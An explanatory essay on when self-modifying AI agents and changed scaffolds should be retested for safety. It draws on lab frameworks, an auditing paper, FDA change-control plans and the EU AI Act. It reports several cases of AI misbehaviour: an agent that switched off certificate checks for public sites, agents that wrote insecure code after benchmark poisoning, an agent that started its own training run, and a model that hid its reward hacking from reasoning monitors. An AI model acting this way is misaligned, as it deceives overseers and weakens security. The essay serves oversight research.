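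Roesner and Kohno cite experiments by Shi and colleagues in which even limited supervision substantially reduced the loss of safety as agents changed themselves. But the supervisors were simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how well a busy, tired engineer would do.

Even with more time, a reviewer can't always tell from reading the instructions how the model will apply them. In one SICA run, the new instruction told the agent to switch off the certificate check when handling "self-signed" certificates, which private test servers often use. A careful engineer might well have approved that. But the model then switched the check off for public sites with valid certificates, and Roesner and Kohno discovered this only when they ran the changed agent on new tasks.

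## When a changed AI system must be tested again

Changing a single bit of a signed program invalidates its signature, so every new version needs a new approval. Linux also runs its verifier on an eBPF program each time the program loads. Both rules are practical because the checks are automatic and quick. Testing an AI system properly takes much longer, and parts of the system may never stop changing. An agent that tries 12 changes an hour, like the one in Karpathy's autoresearch, would try about 2,000 in a week, and an assistant's notes can change after every message. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes need a new test.

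### Triggers tied to training

The leading AI companies publish frameworks for testing their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) examines what prompts a new assessment under three of these frameworks. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.) It finds that the companies already test models with good scaffolds, but schedule the tests mostly around training.

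| Framework | What prompts a new assessment | Would a new scaffold alone do so? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | the end of a post-training run, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour | no |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements after training | at most through the six-month rule |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | among other things, an agent that substantially extends what AI can do | yes, if OpenAI considers the increase substantial |

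Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both raises it ninefold.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues attribute the triggers in the second row to Anthropic's current policy, but those triggers seem to come from the policy it replaced in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies more on published reports about the overall risk from the company's models. Its recommendations for the industry allow one analysis to cover a broad category of models, so each release does not need a new one.

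One of Anthropic's current thresholds concerns AI research. The company would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally rose ninefold in a year, it would rise 81-fold at the doubled rate. The threshold applies whichever part of a system has changed, so a better scaffold counts as much as better weights. But it measures the progress of a whole field, so engineers can't use it to decide whether a change to one agent needs a test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) makes a similarly broad assessment. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

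OpenAI's framework comes closest to covering scaffolds. It includes important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and it treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds keep improving. But deciding whether an agent is a substantial advance takes judgement, and probably some testing first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Monitoring can catch some problems that arise between tests, but OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, so few companies will want to rely on monitoring for everything.

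### The argument for auditing the scaffold

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think that an auditor who checks only for new weights is checking too little. Their argument starts with an agent that revises its work in rounds, each of which raises its average score. Call the starting score V₀, the best score within the agent's reach B, and the gains g₁, g₂ and so on. The gains can't add up to more than the room there was at the start:

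g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T ≤ B − V₀

If the agent starts at 50% and can reach at most 80%, its future gains can total at most 30 points. It could gain 5 points a round for six rounds, but to improve in every round forever, its gains would have to shrink, for example from 15 points to 7.5 to 3.75. So the gains must approach zero as long as the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed.

Now suppose the agent writes a tool that raises the best reachable score to 90%. It has another 10 points of room, and its progress can pick up again although nobody has touched its weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked the algebra in the proof language Lean, but the algebra is easy. The conclusion depends on two assumptions that nobody has measured:

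1. Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes an agent can reach while the weights stay the same. For example, an agent may be stuck because a test sometimes fails for unrelated reasons. It writes a script that isolates the test, and can then check repairs that it had no way to check before.
2. Each set of weights has a highest quality that no scaffold the model could build will exceed.

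If both are true, frozen weights guarantee that progress will level off eventually, but it may come in jumps before then.

If the score has a maximum, such as passing 100% of a benchmark's tests, the inequality also limits an agent whose reachable set keeps growing. A growing set can raise the agent's plateau on a benchmark, but endless steady gains are possible only on work with no top score. Growth doesn't guarantee gains either, since a new tool may be useless, so an audit that looks for growing scaffolds will produce some false alarms.

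The first assumption is plausible. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 20% to 50% without changing its model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This worked better than more structured methods with a strong model but worse with a medium-strength one, as one would expect if the weights limit what a scaffold can add. But these results do not show that the improved agents could solve tasks that the original ones would never have solved in many attempts. That difference may not matter much for safety testing, because an agent that can break into a server half the time needs a new test even if its predecessor could have done it once in a hundred tries.

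The second assumption is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody knows where the ceiling is. A capable model's ceiling could be well above the level at which it becomes dangerous. The assumption also fails if the scaffold can start a training run, as the agent in Irregular's experiment did. SEAL, a system in which a model writes the data for its own fine-tuning, does this by design. It got worse at earlier tasks as the updates accumulated, so changing the weights does not guarantee continued progress either.

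Running more copies of an agent is a different kind of change. Picking the best of their answers cannot beat what the best copy could reach alone, but it gets there sooner. A majority vote could do better, but only if the copies fail on different tasks. The speed still matters to a tester because, if tries are independent, an attack that works on average once in 20 tries has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once across 20 copies.

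### Data without the deciding experiment

For their main test, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave a coding agent 55 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of real programming problems. They used two Claude models and three kinds of feedback between rounds, with five runs of each combination on every task, which makes 1,650 runs. The agent had four rounds to fix each bug. The table shows how much each later round added, on average, to the best share of tests passed so far:

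| Model | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7 points | 3.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet | 15.6 points | 6.8 points | 2.9 points |

The gains shrink, as the theory predicts, but they might have shrunk even if the theory were wrong. The averages include tasks the agent had already solved, which can't improve, and the tasks that remain after each round are harder. The program also stopped as soon as a task passed, so nobody knows what further rounds would have done.

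The evaluator itself was faulty. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues wrote their own scoring program because the official one scores only at the end. Their program rejected 23 of 50 repairs known to be correct. They corrected the main faults and replaced some tasks, which probably made the set easier than the full benchmark. An agent that used the first version of the program to improve itself would have learned partly from the program's errors.

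They also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at their own company, OnCorps. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on, and late changes were typically about half the size of early ones. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools had the same pattern. In those sessions, each change was on average about 0.86 times the size of the one before, compared with 0.77 in the AI sessions. People working without AI also make the big changes first and polish afterwards, so the pattern doesn't require a fixed set of reachable changes.

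The experiment that could decide the matter has not happened. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed it but did not run it. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

1. no tools
2. the ability to run tests
3. the ability to search the code as well
4. the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds

The researchers would count how many tasks the agent could solve at least once in many attempts. If the count rose from one scaffold to the next, the first assumption would hold for these scaffolds. If it stayed the same, checking the weights alone would have missed nothing.

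There is already a good reason to retest after a scaffold change, whatever that experiment finds. Roesner and Kohno's poisoned benchmarks did not change the model's weights, yet some of the resulting agents wrote insecure code every time. The theory covers only capability, but an agent can become more dangerous without becoming more capable.

### How to count small changes

An operator could hash the scaffold at each test and compare the hashes later to see whether it has changed. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, would help because it describes the scaffold in files that people can save and compare. However, Inspect does not record whether an agent extended its own capabilities during a test, for example by writing itself a script. Comparing hashes also would not distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from a new tool.

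The size of a change is not a good guide either, since a few lines of instructions were enough to spoil some of Roesner and Kohno's agents. A rule based on effects seems more sensible, such as requiring a full safety test whenever a quick benchmark score moves by more than 5 points. But if the operator compares each version only with the one just before it, six changes of 3 points each would add up to 18 points without triggering a test. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full test would trigger a new test at the second change. Anthropic's old six-month rule dealt with small improvements more crudely, based on elapsed time.

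Another option is to look at what a system can change, before it changes anything. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. In Irregular's experiment, an auditor could have noticed the agent's combination of permissions before the agent trained anything.

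### Approving a range of changes in advance

Makers of medical software faced a similar problem before developers of AI agents did. A program that reads scans may improve with retraining, but in the United States a significant change normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker can avoid some of these applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the product. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without applying again.

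The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), became final in August 2025. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three things a plan should contain. An imaginary program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays might have a plan like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | retraining the program on images from two more brands of scanner |
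| The method for developing, testing and installing them | use 2,000 images that the program has not seen, and release the update only if it finds at least 92% of the pneumonia cases on both new and old scanners |
| An assessment of their effects | the program should miss fewer cases on the new scanners but may raise more false alarms, so the maker must measure those too |

If the maker later wanted the program to look for tuberculosis as well, this plan would not cover it. The guidance also explains which changes still need a new application, with a flowchart and example scenarios, and covers labelling and quality control (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

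A real example is Caption Guidance, which uses AI to show medical staff how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. The maker used such a plan for future changes, and the FDA singled this out in its 2021 action plan for medical AI.

The approach is similar to Linux's switchable branches, and it works because someone can describe the changes beforehand. A self-modifying agent is useful largely because it finds changes that nobody thought of, such as the record of past scores that the hyperagents added to themselves. So a plan for an agent would probably have to limit where the agent may make changes and what those changes may affect. It might allow new tools that only read files if they pass a fixed set of tests, and require a full review for anything that changes the agent's instructions or its access to a network.

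### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

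The wording is open to interpretation. A provider might write that its agent "may improve its own tools and instructions", which would cover nearly anything. That description is probably too vague to count as a change determined in advance, but somebody has to reject it. In the United States, the FDA reviews each plan. Under the EU's rules, many providers of high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessments, so they would in effect approve their own range of changes.

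The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). Practical experience with the rules will take longer, because the obligations for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and border control, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

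General-purpose models, the kind that power most agents, come under different rules. A company that modifies someone else's model can take on a provider's obligations. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing it took to train the original model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* notes that a modification can substantially change a model's behaviour and risks without much computing. The threshold is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the change could substantially alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That test is better but harder to apply, because a company may not know the answer until it has tested the changed model.

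### A penalty that hid what it was meant to stop

Even a retest done promptly can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that included a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, so the model lost points for writing about shortcuts.

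*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's safety report. The results came from a small run that was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the model's reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in its solutions | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

By the end of the training, the model was apparently hacking more and mentioning it less, so someone who searched only the reasoning would have concluded that the training had cut the problem by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent.

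Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, although it comes from only two runs.

Google's usual trigger would have prompted a new assessment after a full post-training run, but the trigger does not determine what the assessment measures. An approved plan for changes could fail in the same way. If it accepted any update that reduced talk of shortcuts, this update would have passed easily. The signs of hacking in the solutions were more informative because the penalty did not act on them directly. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.
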